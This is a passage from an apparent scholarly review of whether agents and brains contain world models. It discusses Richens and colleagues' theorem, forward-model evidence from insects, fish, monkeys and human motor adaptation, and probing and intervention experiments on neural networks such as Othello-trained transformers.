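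*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues that a program is not just a lookup table if it has passed more tests than a table of its length could store. Passing a finite number of tests is not enough by itself, because a table could store the right response to each. But a table grows with every input it covers, while a program that calculates the responses stays the same length. A commenter on the post objected that almost all real programs mix calculation with lookup, so it matters more which calculation a program performs.

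This argument has force for a truly general agent. The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical memory could hold a separate entry for each. An agent of limited size that succeeds at all of them has to calculate its actions. It might use a list of transition probabilities to do this, but neither the theorem nor the argument about size shows that this is the only way. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* addresses the general question of when agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure.

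### What Richens and colleagues claim, and what is in memory

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. By "encoded" they mean that a procedure can compute the model from the policy, which implies little about the agent's parts. Similarly, one can infer the outdoor temperature from controller A's switching, even though no part of A stores it.

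Richens and colleagues compare their method with *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers in that field often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a variable out of a network's internal activity. A successful probe leaves some doubt about whether the information was in the network, in the probe or in both together. Their algorithm avoids this problem because it is the same for every agent and environment, so it cannot supply the facts about a particular one. It also works without access to the network's internal activity. But it can miss knowledge that a probe would find, for example in an agent that has a good model but plans badly.

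They also criticise the practice of changing a network's internal state and checking that its behaviour changes accordingly. In their view, this assumes that the agent behaves well under interventions, which by the 2024 theorem already amounts to assuming a causal world model, so the reasoning risks being circular. The criticism seems too strong. The experiment can come out either way, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that the behaviour will change. It also provides evidence that a particular part affects what the agent does, which questions about goals cannot provide.

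In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) address the agent's internals more directly by examining what its memory must hold. Suppose an agent heats two houses, one leaky and one well insulated, without being told which one it is in. A cold room needs the high setting in the leaky house and the low setting in the insulated one. If the agent does well in both, its memory must usually differ between the houses when it finds a cold room, because nothing else can make it act differently. Yamin and colleagues prove this for any form of memory, and show that the minimum difference grows as the agent's performance improves.

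A single bit that means "leaky" would be enough, and such a bit might be only a detector. Yamin and colleagues say that this result does not imply that the environment's dynamics can be recovered from memory. Their second theorem does imply this, but it assumes much of its conclusion, because it requires a memory already good enough to predict the value of every action for a family of test goals, each equivalent to a prediction about the next state.

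### What is left of Brooks's claim

Controller B shows why the investigator must look at the opening action. Suppose it is 10 degrees outside and someone sets B's target to 16, 20 and 24 degrees in turn, waiting each time for the room to settle. The heater settles at 0.6, 1 and 1.4. An observer can work out from these numbers that the room loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and 10 degrees. B succeeds at many goals and its behaviour reveals the room's equation, but B doesn't contain that equation. It finds each setting by correcting its errors, so the information comes from the room through the thermometer. In this respect B is the kind of controller Brooks had in mind, which uses the world as its own model.

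The bets rule this out because the agent has to choose before it has seen a single try, so whatever information guides its choice must already be in the agent. Richens and colleagues have therefore shown that Brooks's approach of consulting the world cannot work for every goal. Their theorem does cover agents that observe and correct themselves as they act, provided that they also place the bets well. An agent that can only correct its errors, as B does, has no basis for its opening choice, so it does not meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues expect that where an environment is too complex to learn beforehand, agents will have to do some of their learning while they act.

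## Do nervous systems run forward models? The evidence from movement

When an animal moves quickly, sensory feedback about each movement arrives late. Bin and colleagues note that visual processing alone takes at least 20 milliseconds in a dragonfly and 100 in a person, yet a dragonfly can catch its prey within 150 milliseconds, and a professional baseball player can hit a ball within 500. Correcting errors as they appear seems too slow for this. But speed alone does not prove that an animal runs a forward model, since a better feedback rule or a learned link between two signals might also be fast enough.

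### Flies and fish with inverted vision

If the whole scene drifts to the right, a fly turns right to follow it. This *optomotor reflex* keeps the fly on course when a gust turns it. But when the fly turns left of its own accord, the scene also drifts right across its eyes, which raises the question of why the reflex doesn't turn the fly back.

The nervous system may switch off the reflex during voluntary turns, or it may compare visual input with a copy of the motor command. In 1950 the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt tested these ideas by twisting a fly's head upside down and fixing it there, which reversed the direction of the motion it saw. When the fly began to turn in patterned surroundings, it kept turning in small circles.

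A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the fly commands a turn of c degrees per second and actually turns at v. Its eyes signal a turn s, which equals v if the head is upright and -v if it is inverted. The reflex adds half the difference between the turn it expects and the turn the eyes signal:

v = c + 0.5(expected turn - s)

If the command is 100 degrees per second, the fly turns at these speeds:

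| The reflex during a voluntary turn | Head upright | Head inverted |
|---|---|---|
| stays on and expects no turn | 67 | 200 |
| is switched off | 100 | 100 |
| expects the commanded turn | 100 | 300 |

Normal flies turn freely and inverted flies spin, and only the third row fits both facts. With a reflex twice as strong, the inverted fly's turn would keep speeding up until its muscles reached their limit. Also in 1950, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry reported that fish swam in circles after he surgically rotated an eye by half a turn. He reached a similar explanation and called the copied signal a *corollary discharge*, while von Holst and Mittelstaedt called it an *efference copy*.

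These experiments favour a copied command over a bare reflex or a switch, but the copy in the third row is hardly a forward model. The expected turn is just the commanded turn, with no calculation of what the command will do given the fly's speed or the state of its wings.

In 2004 Barbara Webb surveyed the evidence on whether insects have forward models, and many of the cases require an even simpler mechanism than the fly's. In their review, Bin and colleagues cite Webb for the example of the singing cricket, which uses efference copies to adjust its hearing while it sings. It could do this without a forward model, simply by turning down its hearing during each chirp, much as a locust suppresses its vision during rapid shifts of gaze. But this would also muffle any unexpected noise during a chirp.

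Later recordings from fruit flies show more than a switch of this kind. During fast voluntary turns, the flies' visual neurons receive signals from the motor system with the right size, direction and timing to cancel the visual motion the turn causes. A scaled and delayed copy of the motor command could still produce these signals.

Better evidence for a learned prediction comes from mormyrid fish, which sense other animals through weak electric fields around their own bodies. Their own movements and electric pulses also disturb these fields, so they need to cancel those effects. Nathaniel Sawtell and colleagues repeatedly stimulated the inputs of certain cells whenever the fish was active in a particular way. A cancelling signal gradually appeared in the cells' output, so the fish had learned what input to expect after its own commands. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review, describes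 the fish as a model system for studying how animals learn forward models from the difference between predicted and actual feedback. Bin and colleagues suggest that the fish learns by changing the strengths of the connections to these cells. If so, its model may be closer to Grush's lookup table than to an articulated model, since it could consist of stored links between commands and their sensory effects.

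### Judging the position of an unseen hand

Besides cancelling a signal, a prediction can be used to estimate where the body is. *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration* (Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, 1995) describes an experiment to find out what goes into such an estimate. Eight men each made 300 slow arm movements along a straight line. At the start of each trial, they saw their arm for two seconds. Then the light went out, and they moved left or right, up to 30 centimetres, until they heard a tone. With the other hand, they used a trackball to place a cursor where they thought their thumb was.

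A motor pushed the hand along on some trials and held it back on others. The force was only 0.3 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 grams, according to *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, a conference version of the study by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan.

The men overestimated how far they had moved. The error grew to 0.9 centimetres in movements that lasted about one second, and gradually shrank in longer ones. The variance of their estimates also rose during the first second, then levelled off at about 2 square centimetres. The helping force increased the average error and the resisting force reduced it, but neither changed the variance.

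Wolpert and colleagues compared three ways the brain might make the estimate. If it only added up the effects of its commands, the average error and the variance would keep growing. They found that models relying only on the felt position of the arm could not reproduce the effects of the two forces on the error. A Kalman filter, which uses both the commands and the felt position, reproduced all the main results, provided that its forward model exaggerated the effect of force on the arm.

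A simplified version shows how the error can rise and then fall. Suppose the forward model adds 0.2 centimetres of error every tenth of a second, and sensory feedback from the arm then removes a share of the total error. If that share is zero, the error reaches 2 centimetres after one second and 4 after two. If it is 30 per cent throughout, the error climbs to just under half a centimetre and stays there. But if the share rises steadily from zero to 30 per cent during the first second, the error peaks at about 0.75 centimetres and then falls towards the same half centimetre. A Kalman filter gives feedback more weight over time in this way because its estimate is accurate just after the light goes out and becomes less reliable as the movement continues.

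This favours a forward model over plain feedback, since the men's estimates depended on something besides the latest feeling from the arm. The support is weaker than it may seem from the close fit. Wolpert and colleagues chose several of the filter's settings by trial and error, though they found that the shapes of the curves did not depend much on them. They also added the exaggerated force to the filter because people were already known to overestimate distances, so the filter did not predict the direction of the error. And if pushing on the hand distorts the feeling of where it is, an estimate based on that feeling alone might also depend on the force.

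The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the forward model is articulated. The filter models the arm as a single weight moving along a line, with only a position and a velocity. A lookup table that gave the same predictions would produce the same errors.

### Balancing a pole without seeing it

Misjudging a balanced pole makes a person drop it, whereas misjudging the position of a hand in the dark may have no further effect. If someone balances a one-metre pole on a finger and then holds the finger still, a 1-degree tilt grows to about 3.5 degrees in half a second and to more than 7 in 0.7 seconds. Delayed visual information is therefore a serious problem, and nobody can memorise the right movements because the pole wobbles differently each time.

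Mehta and Schaal (2002), in *Forward models in visuomotor control*, compared several ways a controller could balance a pole using delayed vision. The simplest treats the delayed view as current. A *tapped delay line* calculates the next command from a short record of past signals, so it can allow for the delay without explicitly simulating the pole. Other arrangements predict the pole's present state with a forward model, with or without a Kalman filter. In one test, people used a hand-held device to balance a simulated pole on a screen, and they kept it up when the view went blank for 500 milliseconds. The experiments excluded most of the alternatives, and Mehta and Schaal concluded that a forward model processes the sensory information before the controller uses it.

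This is the strongest behavioural evidence that people use a forward model in control, because a better feedback rule would have no new view of the pole to use during the gap. It also fits Grush's idea of a stand-in, since the prediction replaces the missing view for half a second. Continuing the pole's last visible motion would not be enough, because the person keeps moving the hand, which changes how the pole falls. However, the person can still feel the hand, so the experiment does not show that the prediction uses copies of the commands instead of this feeling.

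When people follow a moving target with their eyes, their eyes normally lag about 130 milliseconds behind it. Bin and colleagues report that the lag disappears when people move the target by hand themselves. A signal about the hand's movement must reach the eyes' controller early, but that signal could come from a learned link between hand and eye commands, without any prediction of the target's position.

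Neither experiment reveals the parts of the model. An experimenter could learn more by telling people that the simulated pole is about to become longer and blanking the view during their first attempts. An articulated model should adapt to the new pole much faster than a lookup table.

### Cerebellar neurons that respond to surprises

Neural recordings can show whether part of the brain computes the difference between predicted and actual movement. Brooks, Carriot and Cullen (2015), in *Learning to expect the unexpected*, recorded from monkeys' deep cerebellar nuclei, which carry the cerebellum's output to the rest of the brain. Some neurons there responded when a motor turned the monkey's head but not when the monkey turned it. When the motor added rotation to a voluntary turn, the neurons responded in proportion to the added rotation. If the brain simply blocked the signal during voluntary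 movement, it would have blocked the response to the added rotation too.

Brooks and colleagues then made a sustained change to the relationship between the monkeys' commands and the resulting head movements. At first, the neurons responded as if something outside the monkey had caused the movement. This response then declined at the same rate as the monkeys' behaviour adapted. A fixed copy of the command could not explain the decline, because it would keep predicting the old movement.

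*Prediction signals in the cerebellum* notes that researchers previously had few clear examples of such predictive output. One came from eyelid conditioning, in which neurons in these nuclei learn to respond to a warning stimulus in time for the animal to close its eye. That task requires only a stored link between a stimulus and a response. The head movements require comparing what happened with what should have followed from the command, so they are much better evidence of a forward model.

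But the neurons that Brooks and colleagues recorded carry the prediction error, so the prediction itself has to come from somewhere else. One candidate is the outer layer of the cerebellum, where Purkinje cells receive thousands of sensory signals and copies of motor commands. According to Bin and colleagues, the regular firing of these cells matches the expected sensory input better than the actual input. A different kind of firing occurs when the two differ and may act as a teaching signal. In *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information*, Zobeiri and Cullen (2024) located macaques' prediction of self-motion in these cells.

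In people, the evidence is less direct. Magnetic stimulation of the cerebellum during a reach causes the errors you would expect if the brain were using an out-of-date estimate of the arm's position, and patients with cerebellar damage make similar errors. Brain imaging results are less consistent. *The role of the cerebellum in adaptation* combined imaging studies in which experimenters altered what people saw or felt as they moved. Contrary to its prediction, its three analyses found no consistent activity in the cerebellum, although the cerebellum was most reliably active in studies that required people to adapt.

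Recordings from the monkeys' neurons show that the prediction can change, but they don't show how the brain represents the head's speed, weight or position when it makes the prediction. A set of adjustable connections from motor commands to expected sensory signals could explain the results just as well as a model with separate parts for these quantities.

### How dragonflies steer

Dragonflies catch other insects in flight, and they have far fewer neurons than monkeys. In a study from the American research institute HHMI, announced in December 2014, Matteo Mischiati, Huai-Ti Lin, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues tracked a dragonfly's head and body together as it hunted. When the prey was a bead moving at a constant speed, the dragonfly turned its head to keep the bead in the same part of its view. The head movements almost exactly cancelled both the bead's motion and the dragonfly's own turns.

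Reacting to each shift of the image would have left a lag, so the head movements are good evidence of prediction. Bin and colleagues, including Mischiati, infer a forward model of the body and a model of the prey, but add that both may be very simple. The model of the prey could be just a running total or two, like controller B's, which is all the internal model principle requires for following something at constant speed without error. Predicting the effects of the dragonfly's own turns takes more, although a suitably filtered copy of the steering command might be enough.

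The rest of the pursuit may depend on a feedback rule. Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, describe how a dragonfly positions itself directly below its prey, lines up its body with the prey's direction of flight and keeps looking straight at it. From there it only has to match the prey's speed and climb steadily. If the prey turns, the dragonfly manoeuvres back into position. Following this rule would lead the dragonfly to a meeting point without any need to calculate one, so the interception itself adds little to the evidence for a forward model, which comes from the head movements.

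### Could the brain move a set point instead?

Researchers in the *equilibrium-point* tradition explain movement without forward models. Muscles and reflexes resist when something pushes a limb away from its posture. In this account, the brain moves an arm by changing the position at which the forces on it balance, and the muscles and reflexes pull the arm there. The brain does not have to calculate the forces, just as a person who turns down a thermostat does not have to calculate how fast the room will cool.

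*A critical evaluation of the force control hypothesis in motor control* (2003) used this approach to criticise the rival view that the brain specifies forces using forward and inverse models. If the brain only added forces, the reflexes that hold the old posture would resist every movement. The review also found "little empirical evidence" that specifically supported either kind of model. It argued that the models were possible solutions to general control problems, and that showing the brain had solved those problems did not show that it had used the models.

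The resisting reflex is the fly's puzzle again, and the equilibrium-point account suggests another way to read the fly experiment. In the third row of the table, the fly's turning speed follows the equation

v = c + 0.5(c - s)

The c in the brackets can be read as a prediction of what the eyes will report, or equally as a new target for the reflex, which now holds the turn at 100 degrees per second instead of zero. Both readings give the same numbers and the same spinning when the head is inverted, so the 1950 experiments do not show that the fly predicts anything.

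This objection is strong against inferences from smooth, accurate movement, which a shifted balance point could also produce, but weaker against the pole experiments. A controller that shifts the arm's balance point must still determine where to shift it, and with the screen blank this depends on where the pole is now. The 2003 review also predates the recordings from monkeys, in which the neurons' responses fell as the animals learned what their commands would do.

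### Learning from errors without a forward model

Another objection is that, although the brain has forward models, it does not use them to adjust movements. In a typical experiment, people reach for a target without seeing their hand, while a cursor on a screen shows where the hand is. The experimenter then rotates the cursor's path by, say, 20 degrees. People gradually learn to compensate by reaching in a different direction, and they keep doing so for a while after the rotation ends, which is called an *aftereffect*. Part of this learning is deliberate aiming, and the rest is *implicit adaptation*, which people neither intend nor notice.

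Most researchers have explained implicit adaptation with a forward model. In this account, when the cursor does not appear where the model predicted, the brain corrects the model and uses it to plan the next reach. *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?* (Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith, 2021) proposes that errors may instead change the policy directly, without a forward model. Controller B works this way. It adds a share of each error to its command and never predicts the temperature.

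The two accounts make almost the same predictions about a rotated cursor, so Hadjiosif and colleagues mirrored the cursor instead, making it move left when the hand moved right. Suppose the target is 10 degrees to the right. If the hand moves 10 degrees right, the cursor goes 10 degrees left and misses the target by 20 degrees. A policy that makes the usual correction, moving the hand right by a tenth of the error, sends the hand 12 degrees right and the cursor 12 degrees left. The error grows to 22 degrees, then to 24.2 on the next reach. B would fail in the same way if someone rewired the heater so that a larger total produced less heat. A planner that used a forward model of the mirror would move the hand left.

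In three experiments with 47 people, implicit adaptation did make the errors larger. But a forward model that could learn only a fixed shift might produce the same result. It would predict that the cursor lands 20 degrees to the left of the hand, and a controller using it would also send the hand further right. Hadjiosif and colleagues therefore relied on how adaptation developed over time and varied between targets, which fitted direct changes to the policy better than changes to a forward model. They accept that there is clear evidence of forward models that track the body's state. Their results are compatible with those from the unseen hand and the pole, but challenge the further claim that the same models guide learning.

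Other studies support parts of this account. *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system* (2021) also found corrections in the wrong direction. People can learn to use a mirror with enough practice, but *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* suggests they do so by building a new controller. In that study, people followed a moving target with a cursor. Those who practised with a rotated cursor showed an aftereffect of about 25 degrees, while those who practised with a mirror showed none.

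Practice can also correct the direction of quick adjustments. In *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives*, people who trained with reversed feedback learned to steer correctly when the target jumped mid-reach. The study attributes this to the brain's stored estimate of how a change in the command changes the error. Such an estimate is a very small forward model, perhaps no more than a plus or minus sign. Direct policy learning also needs such a sign to set the direction of its corrections, though the sign seems to have stayed fixed in Hadjiosif and colleagues' experiments.

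### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies disagree about which signals cause implicit adaptation. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* had argued that people adapt until their hand feels as if it is at the target. Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, tested whether people adapt when the hand does not move. Participants pushed against a fixed handle, and the force normally moved a cursor. During test trials, the cursor followed a rotated path whatever they did, and they were told to ignore it. They still adapted, which suggests that the motor command contributes to adaptation, as a forward model requires. But the cursor's miss could also have changed the policy directly, so the result does not establish that a forward model was involved.

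Simulations suggest that ordinary adaptation experiments may be unable to show whether the brain updates a forward model or updates its control policy directly. Feulner, Perich and Miller, in *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* (2025), trained an artificial neural network to correct its own output from error signals. The same signals could then change the network's connections so that it learned to compensate for a lasting disturbance. This shows that updating a policy is enough for adaptation, but not that brains adapt this way. A 2026 study, *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns*, used a system with a forward model and compared versions in which that model never changed, learned slowly or was correct from the start. Adaptation to a rotation looked the same in all three cases.

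Even the wrong-way response to mirrors may depend on the conditions. Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson (2026), in *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach*, compared a 20-degree rotation with a mirror reversal of similar size, using targets only 10 degrees to either side of the body's midline. They concluded that implicit processes do not contribute to learning the small reversal. This counts against any account in which every visible error automatically changes the policy, but it does not show that people used a forward model instead.

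Some of the disagreement may arise because implicit adaptation is more than one process. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, distinguish *recalibration*, which uses prediction errors to make a chosen movement more accurate, from *implicit aiming*, which affects which movement people choose. To isolate implicit aiming, they showed the cursor 1.5 seconds late, which almost abolishes recalibration, and increased the rotation by only half a degree per trial. When they asked people to stop aiming away from the target and reach straight for it, the reaches still missed by 10 to 14 degrees.

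The size of this miss depended on what people thought had caused their errors. It was larger if the experimenters had told them beforehand that people's movements tend to drift, and smaller if the experimenters had described the coming rotation. People therefore seem to divide an error between their own body and the outside world. B cannot do this, because its single total does not distinguish colder weather from leakier walls. A system that makes the distinction needs at least two quantities, so these results are a small piece of evidence for something like articulated structure. They do not show that the two quantities interact as the arm and the cursor do, or that either belongs to a forward model.

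*Visuomotor Memory Is Not Bound to Visual Motion* (2025) found that a learned correction carried over between two displays that looked different but had the same relative motion between cursor and target. The study leaves open whether people had changed a forward model or a controller, although it notes that learning in the forward model appears to matter more where researchers have assessed both. If a forward model was responsible, its predictions cannot have been tied to one particular moving image, as those of Mel's robot Murphy were. They could have concerned the distance and direction from the cursor to the target, which were the same in both displays.

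## Is information that can be read out of a neural network used as a model?

Researchers can record every number inside a trained neural network, change any of those numbers and run the network again, which they can't do with a brain. Recordings can show that the network contains a correlate of something in the world. To find out whether the network uses that correlate, researchers have to change the numbers that encode it and see whether the network's output changes.

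### What a probe shows

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called *activations*, into another. To find out whether the activations carry information about parts of speech, a researcher can run the network on many sentences, record the activations for each word and label each record "noun", "verb" and so on. The researcher then trains a probe on most of the records to predict the label from the activations alone, and tests it on the rest. A *linear* probe computes only weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network and can combine them in more complicated ways.

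Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe reads its answers from the network or has learned the task itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 used for parts of speech. Nothing about the language explains these labels, so a probe can learn this *control task* only by memorising the label of each word. They tried it on ELMo, a language network of the time:

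| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on the control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference *selectivity*. The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the nonlinear one memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

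*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is only to memorise the labels. A control task therefore detects just one of the ways a probe can succeed by itself. Researchers now adapt the controls to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a right answer when transplanted. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe might have recognised only a state's position. To check this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes did better than the control probes.

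*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations really encode the property. The network may still not use that information, just as controller A never uses the outdoor temperature that an observer can infer from its switching.

A probe may also detect a different property from the intended one. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, discusses Levinstein and Herrmann's tests of probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases below chance. They had probably detected a property that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

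A failed probe proves even less, because the network may be able to use information that a simple probe can't read out. Yetman compares such a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult can too, but the adult may also be able to follow clues that the child can't.

### Changing the state and keeping the input

An intervention tests whether a system uses the information. The researcher changes the internal state, leaves the input alone, and checks whether the behaviour changes as it would if the world were different. Suppose C's room is at 20 degrees and someone overwrites the estimate m with 16. The heater goes to full power, as it should in a room at 16 degrees. Warming the heater's casing by hand has no such effect, although the casing's temperature also correlates with the weather.

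This test requires the right change in behaviour, because damaging a network would also change what it does. Yetman describes an experiment on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of activity that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its original level. The model then mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge. The pattern clearly affects what the model writes. But multiplying it by ten doesn't correspond to a change in the world that would make a particular response correct, so the experiment can't show that the model responded correctly. In a board game, the rules determine what the correct response would be.

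### A network trained on Othello

Othello has a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter squares far from the new disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network, which predicts the next item in a sequence, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play. The network was not given the rules, a picture of the board, or any information about which squares are next to each other, such as B4 and C4. After training, its top prediction was a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for an untrained network. The figure was about 95 per cent for a second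 network, trained on championship games from a collection of about 140,000.

Li and colleagues tested for memorisation by withholding every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. A network trained on games from the remaining three quarters of the game tree still predicted legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time. Different orders of play can lead to the same board, so the training games probably passed through many of the test positions. But the network received only lists of moves, and none of the test lists had appeared in its training data.

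Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong, or about one square per board, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. For the championship network, the lowest error rate was 9.4 per cent, or six squares per board.

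The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the colour of each disc, which was the wrong property. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) showed that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so working out its colour requires combining the label with whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot do this because it only computes a weighted sum.

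Li and colleagues also edited the board inside the network. Starting from a real game, they adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe reported that one chosen square had changed, for example from white to black. The list of moves stayed the same. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Half of the 2,000 test cases used boards that legal play could produce, and half used boards that it could not:

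| Edited board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| not reachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The network's predictions therefore matched a board that was inconsistent with its input. Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations. This is good evidence that the network uses the information their linear probes read.

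Two findings complicate this account. Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit in five successive layers. When they edited only the first, the next layer sometimes restored the original disc, presumably because it still had access to the unedited record of moves. Yetman also reports Nanda and colleagues' finding that, late in a game, the network often selects a move before it has computed the board state. Almost any empty square is legal by then, so the network doesn't need the board state to select a move.

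### More networks and more rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. When trained on all the random games, each model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 per cent.

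Yuan and Søgaard used a method for comparing languages instead of probes, looking for a simple mapping that would line up one model's internal states with another's. After alignment, the similarity scores were mostly between 70 and 97 per cent, which they consider stronger evidence of a learned board than the earlier studies provided. That seems doubtful, because the models they aligned had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted illegal moves between 27 and 38 per cent of the time. These models therefore did not share an accurate board. Yuan and Søgaard also made no interventions, and two networks can share a correlate that neither uses.

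In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) intervened on networks that had learned two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. The same sequence of moves can therefore lead to different boards, depending on the game.

Chawla and colleagues found that a network playing Othello and its variants mostly used the same internal representation of the board for each game. They trained a probe on ordinary Othello and used it to edit the board while the network was playing a variant. This worked nearly as well as using a probe trained on that variant. They also found activity in the middle layers that indicated which game was in progress. By changing this activity, they could control which rules the network applied to an opening that was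 legal in both games.

A third variant kept the ordinary rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions that stood for the squares in the two games had a similarity of 0.03 before a rotation and 0.98 after it, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated in the same way. Chawla and colleagues then ran the network on an ordinary game and rotated its activations partway through. The network went on to predict the right moves under the scrambled names.

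These results go further than the earlier edits by showing that the Othello network's record of the board serves more than one set of rules. The record therefore cannot be just a command to make particular moves, unlike B's running total, which may be just a command to the heater. Chawla and colleagues call this record a "world model", using the term in the looser sense that includes a record of the current state.

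### Good directions from an incoherent map

A program can predict legal moves without any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns rarely fill up.

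Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their *compression* test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. Their *distinction* test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the network finds continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Both tests use only the network's outputs.

They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, or random walks. All three networks gave a possible next turn almost 100 per cent of the time. In the table, the distinction column gives the share of distinguishing continuations that each network found:

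| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

In the last two columns, Vafa and colleagues randomly replaced some of the network's turns with other possible turns to simulate detours. The shortest-path network normally completed 99 per cent of its routes, but only 8 per cent when one turn in ten was replaced. Yet a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91 per cent of the time, so the network contained a very good correlate of its position even though it usually failed to complete routes with detours.

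The compression test is strict. A network fails on a pair of sequences if it gives even one turn in a sampled continuation a probability above 1 per cent after one sequence but not after the other. When Vafa and colleagues lowered that threshold to one in a million, the random-walk network's compression score rose from about 50 to 99 per cent, but its distinction score fell to 11 per cent. The detour test is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and the random-walk network did well on it.

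Vafa and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 98 per cent on compression and 100 per cent on distinction, and nearly always played legal games when the researchers replaced some of its moves. The one trained on championship games scored 0 and 27 per cent, and completed only 5 per cent of games legally when they replaced one move in ten. In both Othello and Manhattan, training on random games or routes produced the more coherent network, probably because expert games and efficient routes cover only a small part of what is possible.

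### Learning a new task from the same world

A network might use its record of the board only to predict moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training networks further on small new tasks. In one test, they gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on a few examples. A network that relied on the board should then give the same label to any two games that had reached the same position, and often different labels to games that had reached different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network that GPT models use) that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 for matching labels on the same position and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A transformer with no training before this task scored 0.71 and 0.84.

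Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal. When they trained a network of another type to output the board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the right set of legal moves. The edits concerned predicting moves, so this result doesn't contradict them. It suggests that the board is less readily available for other tasks, although the extra training also changes the network and may not make good use of what it had already learned.

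In their best-known example, they trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law of gravitation, and in one the force did not depend on distance.

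In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of this failure to the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so at the start of training the network had no information about which intervals were neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly. Computing gravity requires the distance to the sun, which is hard to calculate from such rough coordinates.

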